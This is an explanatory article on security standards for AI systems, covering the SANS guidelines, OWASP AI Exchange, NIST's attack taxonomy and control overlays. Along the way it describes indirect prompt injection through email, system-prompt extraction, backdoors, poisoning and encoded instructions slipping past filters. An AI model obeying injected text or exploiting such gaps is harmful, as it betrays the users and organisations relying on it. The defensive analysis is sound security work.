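# Cybersecurity standards and vulnerability remediation for AI systems

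## What an AI system is made of, and who sets security rules for it

Cybersecurity standards for AI systems are published rules and recommendations for protecting software that relies on machine learning. They cover who may access the software, how to test it, how to report its flaws and how to fix them (vulnerability remediation). Most of the practice comes from ordinary software, where a programmer writes the steps a computer follows. In machine learning, developers instead run a training procedure that derives behaviour from examples. The result is a model, a very large set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

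An AI system includes the model, the data, the software that runs the model, the application that people use, any connected tools and the users' access rights. For example, a company might give its staff an assistant built on a large language model (a model trained to generate text) that it rents from a supplier. The assistant uses internal documents to answer questions, reads incoming email and sends replies. Each part of this system gives an attacker a different opportunity.

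### The parts of the system

The supplier trained its model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2, describes how little control any single organisation has over such data. A dataset is often a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and change their content. If the dataset's publisher also issues cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the content does, a downloader can detect the change. Hashes can't reveal whether the original content was malicious.

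Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour, which the supplier stores as files. Anyone who copies these files has the model, and altering them changes what the assistant does. A company that downloads a public model instead of renting one also risks getting a model that an attacker published with hidden behaviour in its weights. Such behaviour can survive fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower data. *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), published by the training institute SANS, warns that attackers can also use some of the mechanisms for sharing models to insert malicious code.

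Serving software loads the weights, accepts requests over a network and returns the output. It is ordinary code with bugs and third-party libraries, and an intruder can break in through it without knowing anything about machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

The top layer is the application, which in the example is written by the company's own developers. It contains the system prompt (standing instructions that the application places before each request) and the code that passes text between the model, the document store and the mail server. If this code runs the model's output as a command without checking it, anyone who can influence the output can control what gets run. The system prompt can also leak. In some tests on certain language models, researchers recovered more than 60% of prompts with a small set of fixed queries,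 such as a request to repeat the whole conversation.

The assistant answers from internal documents using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application fetches relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who can write to the document store can therefore influence the answers, and researchers have shown that one crafted document can be enough.

When an AI assistant has access to tools, bad text can lead to harmful actions. An assistant that can only talk may mislead an employee, while one that can send email may send the employee's files to a stranger. The assistant's access rights limit the damage, so if it can open every mailbox in the company, anyone who takes control of it can too.

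### What attackers want, and how they get it

Security engineers judge harm by three properties. Confidentiality means only authorised people can read information, integrity means data and behaviour stay as their owner intended, and availability means users get timely and reliable service. Vassilev and colleagues keep these properties but call the first "privacy", because machine-learning researchers use that word for both secrets about the model and personal data the model exposes. For generative AI, which produces text or images, they add a fourth category, misuse, where the aim is to get round the owner's restrictions on the output.

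One malicious email to the company assistant could serve any of the first three aims. It could contain instructions to forward certain messages to an outside inbox, which breaches confidentiality, or to summarise a document falsely, which breaches integrity. It could also make the model do a long, pointless task before each answer, making the service too slow to use. Researchers have also described an email that makes the assistant send copies of the attack to everyone in the user's contact list, like a computer worm.

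All of these are cases of prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in a document, web page or email that the model processes, and the user is often the victim.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. The best-known cases come from image recognition, where small changes have made a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The same approach works against models that separate malware from harmless files.

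Two classes of attack can begin during training. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour set off by a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small white square in the corner of a picture. Attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or changing the model's weights directly. The trigger is rare in normal use, so the model can pass its usual tests.

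An attacker can steal a model by copying its weight files or by model extraction, which means sending the model many queries and inferring its internals from the replies. Extraction cannot produce an exact copy, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but researchers have used it to recover some internal dimensions and one layer of commercial language models. An attacker can use even a partial copy to practice other attacks without being observed.

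A model can also leak its training data. Some attacks prompt it with the start of a memorised passage and let it complete the rest, which can include email addresses and phone numbers. Others, called membership inference attacks, determine only whether a particular record was in the training set, but even that can be damaging if the records belong to hospital patients.

These attacks differ greatly in the access they require. Poisoning requires influence over training data, and extraction requires the ability to send queries. Indirect prompt injection requires only the ability to change something the model will read, which the taxonomy calls resource control. If an assistant reads incoming email, anyone who knows the address has that ability. Vassilev and colleagues give each class of attack an identifier, and indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015. In June 2025, NIST announced that one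 page of the identifier index contains an error, which it plans to correct in a later revision.

### Guidelines, standards, directives and laws

A guideline is advice that an organisation may ignore. A standard is a specification that a recognised body has agreed through a formal procedure. Following a standard is also normally voluntary, unless a contract, purchasing rule or statute requires it. A government directive is an order from an authority to the organisations under it. A law binds everyone within its scope, and courts or regulators enforce it. People in the field use "standard" loosely for all four, which makes it harder for a company to tell which ones it must follow.

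| Body | What it is | Its part in AI security | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS Institute | Training and research institute | Critical AI Security Guidelines | Nobody |
| OWASP | Non-profit community for software security | AI Exchange; Top 10 risk list for language models | Nobody |
| NIST | US federal agency for measurement and standards | Attack taxonomy; AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody, for these two documents |
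| CISA | US federal agency for cyber defence | Catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities; directives | Federal civilian agencies, for the directives |
| MITRE | US non-profit research organisation | ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI | Nobody |
| CVE Program | International programme with US government funding, long run by MITRE | Public identifiers for vulnerabilities | Organisations that assign the identifiers |
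| ISO and IEC | International standards organisations | Joint standards such as ISO/IEC 27090 on AI security | Those whom a contract or law obliges |
| ETSI | European standards organisation | Specifications for securing AI | Those whom a contract or law obliges |
| ENISA | Cybersecurity agency of the European Union | Good-practice framework for AI | Nobody, for its guidance |

NIST states in a footnote to AI 100-2 that "guidance" does not have its regulatory meaning there, and that the document creates no legal requirement and no legal defence. Following it therefore does not in itself protect a company in court.

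The bodies also do different jobs, and none does all of them. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) finds that the OWASP and ENISA material helps to organise knowledge about risks but does not list individual vulnerabilities, whereas ATLAS describes how attackers operate. The open-source AI Vulnerability Database is the closest thing to a CVE list for AI alone, but it is small. The paper counts 40 vulnerability entries in it, all from 2022 and 2023.

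Wording from voluntary guidance can later end up in requirements that companies have to meet. The software engineer Rob van der Veer started OWASP's AI Exchange in October 2022 as a privacy and security guide. According to the Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, he also works on the European and international standards. The Exchange reports that, through an official liaison, it has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090 and another 70 to prEN 18282, a draft European standard meant to support the EU's AI Act.

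In a 2025 flyer, SANS makes a bolder claim about the same partnership, saying it is "defining the standards" for safe AI adoption. It counts more than 70 pages contributed to ISO/IEC 27090 and more than 40 to the security standards for the AI Act. These are SANS's own figures, and pages contributed to a draft may not end up in force. The standards organisations decide what goes into a standard, so drafting text does not give SANS authority over it.

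### How SANS came to look like a standard setter

SANS was founded in 1989 as a cooperative for research and education, and training and certification are still central to its work, according to SANS's *The Highest Standard in Cybersecurity Education*. Its reputation for setting standards owes much to a list known as the "SANS Top 20", which SANS wrote with others and did not ultimately own.

In *What's in a Name?*, Tony Sager recalls that by the mid-2000s the group of vulnerability analysts he led at the US National Security Agency kept finding the same problems in every system it examined. The organisations it advised had more guidance than they could absorb and mostly asked what to do first. Sager called a meeting, which produced a two-page letter to friends in government. The letter grew into a volunteer project under the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think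 tank. The project drew up 20 controls, which are technical or organisational safeguards that an organisation should put in place. It then moved to SANS for support, which is how the controls got their popular name.

Other accounts give SANS an earlier role. *A Critical View on CIS Controls* says that SANS and the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, approached the NSA with the idea of a shorter list. SANS's own history, quoted by Security Current, describes a consortium whose draft went to several hundred organisations in early 2009 and drew comments from more than 50. Sager is a first-hand witness, though he wrote as a CIS executive. In every version, the list was a joint effort, and it appealed to people because it was short and started from attacks that had actually been seen.

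SANS later handed the controls to the Council on CyberSecurity, which became part of CIS in 2015, according to CIS's *Celebrating 20 Years of Cybersecurity*. CIS now maintains them as the CIS Critical Security Controls, but they are still associated with SANS. The newsletter Resilient Cyber began its review of an earlier draft of the SANS guidelines for AI with the old controls and suggested that many readers would want an AI equivalent. The new guidelines are similar to the controls. Practitioners wrote them, SANS invites anyone to propose changes, and adoption is voluntary.

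### Errors in code and errors in learned behaviour

All these bodies inherited a way of working that assumes a flaw can be traced to a specific place. If the assistant's serving software crashes on an overlong request, for example, an engineer traces the crash to a function, corrects a few lines and releases a patch that removes the flaw for every customer who installs it. Much of an AI system is code that can be fixed this way.

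When a model obeys a malicious email, there is no such line to correct. Vassilev and colleagues trace the problem to the model receiving data and instructions through the same channel. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. That remedy isn't available for a language model, which receives the system prompt, the employee's question and the stranger's email as one run of text. The model's ability to tell them apart is learned, so further training can improve it but can't guarantee it.

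Organisations can often audit open-source code for vulnerabilities, but they may have no comparable way to inspect a model's weights. Abugharbia and colleagues warn that even if an organisation finds a backdoor, fine-tuning may fail to remove it. Retraining a model to resist attacks can also reduce its accuracy elsewhere.

Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore can't rule it out. The result proves that such prompts exist, but not that an attacker can find one easily. Testing is still worthwhile, according to the NIST taxonomy, because it makes attacks take more effort.

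Application designers can assume that the model will sometimes produce malicious output and build the rest of the system accordingly. The company in the example might require an employee's approval before the system sends any message outside the company. The model would still be just as easy to fool, but fooling it would no longer be enough to get a confidential file out by email.

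## What the SANS Critical AI Security Guidelines ask for

The SANS guidelines are recommendations for organisations that build, buy or run AI systems. Version 1.3, dated December 2025, covers eight categories of controls in about 16 pages. Abugharbia and colleagues give most topics a few sentences or bullet points and a link to the OWASP AI Exchange, which explains the same controls at greater length.

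### From six categories to eight

The SANS Institute announced version 1.0 of the guidelines in 2025, and a draft of v1.1 was circulating by July. *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.1*, by Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, focuses on generative AI and uses six categories: access controls, data protection, deployment strategies, inference security (protecting a model while it answers requests), monitoring, and governance, risk and compliance. Resilient Cyber reviewed a further draft, v1.2.

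SANS and the OWASP AI Exchange announced a partnership on 1 July 2025. SANS Institute's *SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls* (2025) describes a plan to combine v1.1 of the guidelines with the Exchange's 200 pages of material, keeping the guidelines' six categories. Version 1.3 has eight categories, which match the eight groups into which the OWASP AI Exchange sorts its more than 50 controls. SANS seems to have moved towards OWASP, at least in structure.

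| Category in v1.1 | Where its main advice is in v1.3 |
|---|---|
| Access controls | Conventional security controls |
| Data protection | Conventional security controls; data minimisation and obfuscation |
| Deployment strategies | Supply chain management; limits on model behaviour; input and output handling |
| Inference security | Limits on model behaviour; input and output handling; data and model engineering |
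| Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Governance, risk and compliance | Governance, risk and compliance; supply chain management |

Abugharbia and colleagues merged access control and data protection because the two overlap. Restricting who can open a file also protects the data in it, and it can be unclear whether model weights should count as data. The merged category also lets a company add AI to its information security management system, the policies and procedures it already uses to manage security, without creating a parallel system.

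Version 1.3 also has new material on training techniques, human oversight, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools) and incident response. The draft told organisations not to share critical models, because an attacker with a copy can practise on it. Version 1.3 keeps this warning but weakens it by adding that a similar public model may be just as useful to the attacker.

Version 1.3 omits some useful remarks that Abugharbia and colleagues made in v1.1: test results might call for retraining, a register of model versions makes it possible to return to an earlier one, and audit logs may themselves contain sensitive data. Version 1.3 drops the warning about logs even though it recommends more extensive logging.

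Version 1.3 appears to be the latest as of October 2026. SANS Institute's *Free AI Security Resources* still listed the guidelines in June 2026, without a version number. A newer working draft could exist on GitHub, where SANS Institute's *The Future of AI Security Needs Your Voice* directs contributors. Readers may also come across the old six-category structure, which SANS Institute describes in material on its Secure AI Blueprint.

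### The claim about international standards

SANS claims in its flyer that, through the partnership, it contributed content "adopted into ISO/IEC 27090 and the EU AI Act". This can't be literally true of the Act, which the draft v1.1 itself dates to August 2024, almost a year before the partnership began. The content could only have gone into a standard that supports the Act, which is how the OWASP AI Exchange describes its own contribution to the draft prEN 18282.

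SANS text could plausibly have reached the AI Act's security standard through Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange and contributes to the SANS guidelines. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) names him as co-editor of that standard. But the partners give different page counts for the Act's standards, and the Exchange had been producing material for years before SANS joined it, so SANS did not necessarily write the pages that OWASP contributed. None of the figures come from ISO or the European standards committees. A SANS contribution seems likely, but its size is unconfirmed.

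The partnership has since widened. In April 2026, SANS, OWASP, NIST, the Center for Internet Security and three other organisations formed MOSAIC to coordinate guidance on AI security. Its first tasks include agreeing on definitions of "safety", "security" and "risk". SANS says the group was formed in response to defenders who found that respected bodies gave conflicting advice.

### Zero model trust

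Version 1.3 introduces the term "zero model trust", which Abugharbia and colleagues define as the principle that AI models cannot be fully trusted and need external controls and validation. It resembles "zero trust" in network security, where a system checks every request, including those from inside the company's own network. Zero model trust means assuming that the model will sometimes make mistakes or follow an attacker's instructions, and putting the important checks in ordinary software around it. One reason, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls*, is that some errors are normal in machine learning even without an attack.

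The principle matters most for access rights. Suppose the company assistant's document store contains salary records that only the personnel department may read. The developers could add a line to the system prompt telling the model to show salaries only to personnel staff. The application would then pass the records to the model for every relevant question and rely on it to withhold them from other employees. An employee who claimed to work in personnel, or who asked for the figures as part of a story, might get them.

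Abugharbia and colleagues recommend putting access control lists, which record who may open each document, in the retrieval system. The application checks the signed-in employee's rights before it fetches anything. If the employee can't open the salary records, the model never receives them, so no prompt can make it repeat them. Abugharbia and colleagues add that answering from retrieved documents reduces the model's tendency to invent facts.

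According to the OWASP AI Exchange, the searchable index behind a retrieval system rarely enforces the same permissions as the documents' original source. Deleting a document, or restricting who can read it, doesn't automatically remove the copies in the index. A company would need to carry over its permissions to the index and keep them up to date.

Even perfect permissions don't prevent an attack that runs in an authorised person's session. If a personnel manager asks the assistant to summarise her inbox, hidden instructions in one email can direct it to the salary records, which it can read because she can. The Exchange uses the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make a data leak like this possible: the attacker can get text into the model's input, the model has access to sensitive data, and the system can send data out. The company can remove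 the last condition by blocking the assistant from sending anything to an outside address during that session.

SANS has since applied the same reasoning to agents. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that SANS and the cloud provider AWS regard prompt instructions as suggestions and "default-deny" as the real control, meaning that the software surrounding the agent blocks every action not explicitly allowed.

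### Protecting data, and not handing it over

Abugharbia and colleagues recommend several conventional security controls. Users should sign in to internal AI systems, and each person and program should have only the access its job requires (least privilege). They also recommend encrypting model files and running models in protected areas of a processor, because someone who can replace or change a model can quietly disable whatever depends on it. For example, if one model checks another's answers, an attacker who alters the checker can get bad answers through without touching the model that writes them.

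The company in the example rents its model, so the supplier guards the weights. The company has to guard the document store and the key its application uses to access the supplier's service. Write access to the store needs as much attention as read access. The guidelines recommend a controlled upload process, a log of changes and checks for unauthorised edits. An employee could still add a subtly false travel policy through the approved process, so someone who knows the subject should review documents that many answers depend on.

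Data minimisation means that the company should give a model only what each task requires, because the model may reveal anything in its input. To answer a question about parental leave, the assistant needs a few paragraphs of policy and perhaps the employee's start date, but not the whole personnel file. The system prompt shouldn't contain passwords or confidential business rules, since attackers may recover it.

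The same category includes obfuscation, which means making data less revealing while keeping it useful. One method is differential privacy, in which engineers add a measured amount of noise so that an observer can't infer much about any one person. Another is to train on synthetic records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones. These methods would matter more if the company trained a model on its own data. The guidelines name both methods but don't specify how much noise to add or how to check that synthetic records don't reveal real ones, so an engineer would need other sources to apply them.

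### Suppliers and the people who train models

For a company that rents its model, supply chain management is largely a matter of contracts. The SANS guidelines advise settling whether the supplier may keep the company's data or train on it, and what prevents the data from ending up in logs. Running a model locally avoids some of these questions, but it requires enough computing power, and the model may reason less well than the best commercial ones. The OWASP AI Exchange points out that an external supplier has to receive text in readable form for the model to process it. Encrypting the connection therefore protects the assistant's emails only on the way to the supplier.

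The SANS Critical AI Security Guidelines recommend that companies red-team a downloaded public model by hand before using it, attacking it to look for unwanted behaviour. Developers could then take approved models from an internal collection. The guidelines also recommend an AI bill of materials, an inventory of the system's models, datasets and code, and suggest limiting who sees it because it could help an attacker.

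Data and model engineering covers changes to the model itself. In adversarial training, engineers add manipulated inputs to the training data so that the model learns to handle them correctly. They can also clean the training data, combine several models or choose a smaller model with fewer abilities to exploit. Whoever trains the model has to do most of this work, so the company's main option is to ask its supplier which of these steps the supplier has taken.

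The company can directly use this category's warning about unusual forms of input. Safety training often works best in the main training language, and a request that a model refuses as text may get through as an image. In tests for the draft, Abugharbia and colleagues found that many models could read Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) or Morse code without any hint about the format. The models included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, which are now old. An attacker could therefore email the assistant encoded instructions that a filter for suspicious English phrases would miss. If the assistant never needs to decode such text, the company's application can reject it before it reaches the model.

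### Limits, filters and monitoring

The category on limiting model behaviour follows most directly from zero model trust. Besides moving access checks outside the model, Abugharbia and colleagues advise giving the model as few functions as the job allows, and against assigning several tools to one agent. The company assistant goes against this advice because it searches documents, reads email and sends replies. The developers could split it so that the part that reads outside email can't search confidential documents or send anything. This would make the product clumsier, because some replies need information from the documents, but a malicious email could no longer reach all of these functions at once.

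The same category includes human oversight. A person should approve high-stakes actions in advance, while for moderate risks it may be enough to watch the system and be able to stop it. The company has to decide which actions need approval. For example, it might require approval for any message to a customer that has an attachment, and only monitor replies that arrange internal meetings. If employees have to approve hundreds of harmless messages a day, they may stop reading them, so it is better to reserve approval for actions that could do serious damage.

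Version 1.3 uses the term "guardrail" inconsistently. The main text defines guardrails as rules that instruct a model on how to respond, while the glossary describes them as filters on the model's inputs and outputs. The difference matters for zero model trust because an instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas a separate filter can still block a message after the model has been manipulated. A company that buys a product with "guardrails" should ask which kind it has.

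Under input and output handling, the guidelines recommend filters that check every prompt before the model receives it and every answer before anyone uses it. A system that adds retrieved documents to the prompt needs another check afterwards to catch indirect prompt injection. Labelling untrusted parts, such as the body of an email, can also reduce that risk. Abugharbia and colleagues still consider input controls alone insufficient. An output check on the assistant could look for unfamiliar recipients or confidential file names before a message leaves the company.

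Monitoring is meant to catch what the other controls miss. The guidelines ask the company to log how people and programs use the assistant and to watch for drift, meaning changes in its behaviour over time. A sudden rise in refusals could mean that someone is probing the assistant or has tampered with it. A routine update by the supplier could also cause the rise, so an investigator needs to know which version of the model was running. The guidelines don't suggest how large a change should trigger an alert, and a sensible threshold would depend on how much the assistant's normal use varies.

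### Governance, testing and the advice against bans

Under governance, Abugharbia and colleagues recommend a board to oversee the use of AI and a policy that directs employees to safe products. They don't think security teams should try to forbid AI, because employees can easily get round a ban and useful business software without AI is hard to find. They also claim in a heading that the biggest risk of AI is not using it. This is a judgement about business more than about security, and they offer no evidence comparing this risk with any other.

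The OWASP AI Exchange is more cautious. It advises companies to consider whether AI is the right choice for a problem, and notes that removing an unnecessary AI component removes all its risks. This seems the better advice for an individual product. A company can allow AI in general and still decide to use ordinary software for a payroll calculation.

The governance category also covers testing. Organisations should regularly test their applications and, if possible, the underlying models, even when the supplier has already done so. They should red-team the AI system and run penetration tests on the infrastructure around it, including the document index and connected services. Testers would send the assistant malicious emails and try to break into the server that holds its documents. The supplier can't run these tests because it doesn't have the company's documents or mail server. The guidelines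 don't specify how often to test or which methods to use.

### Agents and incidents

The main worry about agents is that they will do more than their task requires. Abugharbia and colleagues recommend defining what each agent may do, running it in an isolated environment and checking each action against a list of permitted ones. They also want agents to pass decisions to a person when their confidence is too low. This safeguard fits poorly with zero model trust if the model estimates its own confidence. A model that has accepted a false instruction may be confident about following it, so the agent should ask for approval before any risky action, however confident it appears.

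The section on incident response is mostly about collecting evidence. It recommends recording prompts, retrieved documents, outputs and tool use so that investigators can reconstruct an attack. If the assistant forwarded a contract to a stranger, these records could show which email contained the instructions and which documents the model had seen. The section also recommends recording the model's normal state, for example with cryptographic hashes of the model files. A company that rents its model usually can't hash the supplier's files, but it can hash its own system prompts and check them for changes.

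The section has no steps for containing an attack or recovering from it. The company would have to work out how to cut off the assistant's access to email, what to do with messages already in the outbox, and when it is safe to turn the assistant back on.

### What the guidelines leave out

Suppose a tester hides instructions in an invoice and gets the assistant to send a confidential contract outside the company. Version 1.3 contains several controls that could prevent a repeat, but it has no procedure for reporting the problem to the model's supplier, no scale for rating its severity, no deadline for repairing it and no criterion for deciding whether the repair is good enough. A company could leave such a problem unfixed for a year and still truthfully claim to follow the guidelines.

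Flexibility is justified because a travel agency with a chatbot for staff questions doesn't need the same controls as a medical device manufacturer. The OWASP AI Exchange also warns that many controls are expensive and that some make a model less accurate. A company that rents its model can't retrain it, so a fixed retraining deadline would make no sense. SANS Institute recommends that organisations start with less critical uses and expand once their safeguards have proved adequate, which is hard to fit into a single timetable.

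But these reasons only count against a single deadline for everyone. The guidelines could still have asked each organisation to choose its own deadlines, publish a contact for people who find flaws, and record its reasons for leaving a flaw unrepaired. A small company could do all of this on one page. Many organisations probably need this. SANS Institute's *AI use in cybersecurity jumped from 50% to 78% in a year* (2026) summarises a commercially sponsored survey of 536 practitioners, in which 76% had a role in governing their organisation's AI. More than half said they had no formal audit framework to support that role.

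The partners have published other documents that fill part of the gap. OWASP has an AI Security Verification Standard, a checklist with three levels that an assessor can use to examine an application. In May 2026, SANS Institute (2026) released a maturity model. Chris Cochran, who wrote it, said that security leaders had read the global standards and "still did not know what to do on Monday morning". The model rates an organisation's AI security in five stages, with metrics and scores that require evidence.

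The maturity model is also flexible, since SANS maintains that no single stage is right for everyone. SANS considers a 30-person company with evidence for Stage 2 more secure than a large one that claims Stage 3 without documentation. As SANS describes it, the model scores an organisation's whole programme, so a company could use it to plan a year's work on AI security but would need another way to decide how urgently to deal with the malicious invoice.

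## How general security standards are adapted to machine learning

SANS wrote its guidelines specifically for AI, but many organisations already follow a general security standard and want to know how it applies to a machine-learning model. Some standards bodies have added AI guidance to an existing catalogue of controls, while others have written a separate standard.

### The case for each approach

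NIST has mostly chosen to adapt existing security standards to AI. In the slides for the *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), a public meeting in January, NIST staff argued that the controls for AI systems will largely resemble those for other software. The server that runs a company's email assistant, for example, needs the same logins, logs and backups as any other server. Security chiefs had told NIST staff that daily operations already took up all their time, and people in the field had asked NIST not to recreate what already exists. An organisation that adapts its existing controls can also keep its procedures for checking them.

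An adapted catalogue is of little use to a company that has never used the original. It also inherits the original's assumptions, including that a flaw can be fixed once it is found. A separate standard can start from attacks on models and divide duties between the company that trains a model and the company that uses it. A small firm could then ask its supplier to follow that one document.

A separate standard gives a security team a second list that overlaps with its first, and it can take years to write. ISO and IEC began work on ISO/IEC 27090, their standard on attacks against AI systems, in 2022 and published it in October 2026. The blog post *AI security standard 27090*, written shortly before publication, attributes such delays to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree. But adapting a catalogue can be slow too, and NIST is behind its own schedule.

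Adapting general security standards seems the better choice for the ordinary software around a model, because the attacks and remedies are mostly the same as for other software. It is much less clear that an existing control can cover behaviour a model has learned.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists outcomes that an organisation should aim for and lets the organisation choose how to achieve them. It has six Functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), which divide into Categories and then Subcategories. Each Subcategory is a single outcome, such as having a process for receiving and responding to vulnerability disclosures. A Community Profile sets priorities among these outcomes for one sector or technology.

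Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, do this for AI. NIST released their text, numbered IR 8596, as an "initial preliminary draft" on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft has three focus areas:

- **Secure** is about protecting AI systems, their supply chains and the other systems and data they rely on.
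- **Defend** is about using AI for security work, such as sorting real threats from a flood of alerts.
- **Thwart** is about resisting attackers who use AI, for instance to write convincing malicious emails.

Only the first of these is about securing the company's assistant. The other two would apply even if the company had no AI products, since its employees could still receive emails that a criminal wrote with a language model.

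Six tables, one for each Function, fill more than 70 pages and list a proposed priority of 1, 2 or 3 for every Subcategory in each focus area, with notes on what AI changes. A security manager can therefore start with the outcomes that matter most for the assistant. Megas and colleagues assume that the organisation already has a security programme it can add these points to.

The draft Profile deliberately doesn't define AI. Its examples range from large language models to search engines and expert systems, some of which follow hand-written rules. This breadth makes the Profile widely applicable but limits how precise its advice can be.

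Megas and colleagues write that AI vulnerabilities are harder to predict, verify and diagnose than those of other computer systems, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data. A framework that sets out outcomes can accommodate such flaws fairly easily, because it can list managing a risk as an outcome without specifying a repair, but the organisation still has to find a measure that works.

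The Profile remains unfinished. After the workshop, NIST held three online working sessions in April and May 2026. NIST (2026) planned to discuss clearer wording for the priorities and considerations in the first session. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's renamed web page, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The next version will be an initial public draft.

### Overlays for five kinds of AI use

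NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls. Organisations start from one of three baselines, which are sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. The moderate baseline has almost 300 entries. An overlay adapts a baseline to one kind of system by adding, changing or removing controls. Overlays already exist for several kinds of system, including industrial equipment and high-performance computing.

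NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the plan for the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project. The project has five use cases, which NIST intends to cover in four documents and a general introduction.

| Use case | Planned document | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | IR 8605A | Models that forecast or classify, such as those that review job applications |
| Generative AI | IR 8605B | Models that create text, images or other content, including assistants |
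| AI developers | IR 8605C | Protection of models and related material during development |
| Single agent | IR 8605D | An agent that makes decisions and acts with limited supervision |
| Multiple agents | IR 8605D | Agents that coordinate their actions |

An organisation can combine overlays. The company's assistant generates text and sends email, so it would probably need both the overlay for generative AI and the one for agents.

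NIST first aimed to release a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its annotated outline for the January workshop, NIST (2026) moved this to the third quarter of the fiscal year, April to June 2026. It also planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allow.

On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project COSIS, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence" as a recent executive order requires of federal agencies. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed no public draft later than the January outline. That outline covers only predictive AI and includes sample controls to show how the finished overlay might look. Nobody can yet comply with an official NIST overlay for AI, so a supplier that claims to comply with one must be referring to something else.

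### How to tailor a control

NIST's method starts with a use case. One of the two use cases in the outline is a model that reads job applicants' CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening. The organisation later updates the model with the results of interviews and hires. An applicant can therefore influence the model's input and, less directly, its future training data.

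The organisation next uses NIST's attack taxonomy to assess the risks and selects controls to reduce them. Finally, it compares the selected controls with those it already has. The outline assumes that the organisation has a working security programme and has implemented the moderate baseline.

Each control then goes through a similar process. Take SP 800-53's vulnerability scanning control, RA-05, which requires an organisation to look for vulnerabilities at a frequency that it chooses. An engineer would tailor it to the CV model as follows:

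1. Start from the existing control and record whether it is in the moderate baseline. RA-05 is, so the company should already have a scanning process.
2. Identify the AI components it should cover. The outline names machine-learning frameworks, specialised libraries, changing computing resources and model files.
3. Add guidance or fill in a blank. NIST proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk.
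4. Decide what evidence would show compliance. The company could keep an inventory of the model's components and a dated scan report for each important update.

The outline's template has no field for the fourth step. For that step, NIST expects organisations to use SP 800-53A, its existing guide to assessing controls, in which assessors examine records, interview staff and test whether safeguards work. This is adequate for a software library, which a scanner can check for known vulnerabilities, but a clean scan of the CV model's files wouldn't show that the model resists manipulation.

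A NIST overlay adapts the security controls in SP 800-53 to a particular technology or setting. It can change a control's requirement, the values that each organisation fills in, or the explanatory discussion. Of the 11 worked examples for AI, RA-05, which covers vulnerability scanning, fills in a value, the other ten only add discussion, and none changes a requirement. Discussion in SP 800-53 explains a control without adding obligations, so a company could ignore most of the new AI text and still meet the controls as written.

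The overlay's larger change is to add controls to the moderate baseline. Six of the 11 examples aren't in that baseline, including threat modelling by developers and quality metrics that a model should meet before deployment. In the outline, NIST lists 48 more candidates, from output filtering to automatic voltage control, and notes that the list is incomplete. NIST could still change some of the requirements in the full draft.

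### Least privilege, input validation and flaw remediation

Least privilege (AC-06) carries over well to machine learning because SP 800-53 already applies it to programs acting for people as well as to people. NIST's outline suggests giving separate identities to the training pipeline, the service that runs the model and the program that monitors it. Each account would have access only to the datasets, model files and computing power it needs. An attacker who took over the monitoring account for the CV model couldn't use it to change the training data.

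An assessor can check this control in the usual way, by reviewing the list of permissions and trying to open a forbidden dataset from the monitoring account. The control's main limit is that it covers files but not what a model has learned from them. If the company trains the model on confidential personnel records and later removes the model's access to them, the model still retains what it has memorised.

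Input validation (SI-10) carries over only partly to machine learning. Under SP 800-53, organisations should check that inputs have the expected format and content, such as length, character set and numerical range. The outline's other use case is a model that predicts from sensor readings when machines will need maintenance. An ordinary program can reject a temperature that no working sensor could report, but it can't easily recognise a set of individually plausible readings that an attacker has chosen to make the model miss a fault.

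CVs are harder to check. The application can restrict file type and size and look for white text on a white background. But an applicant may also find ordinary phrases that the model overvalues, which no format check will catch. One version of SI-10 restricts inputs to trusted sources. This could work for the company's own sensors, but a recruitment system has to accept files from strangers.

NIST lists SI-10 only as a candidate and has not yet written AI guidance for it. The nearest worked example is SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands, where NIST advises checking incoming data for system commands much as programmers detect SQL injection. This makes sense when an attacker hides a real database command in a CV, but it would be much less reliable against prompt injection. Evidence for SI-10 should therefore include attack tests on the whole system as well as proof that the format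 checks run.

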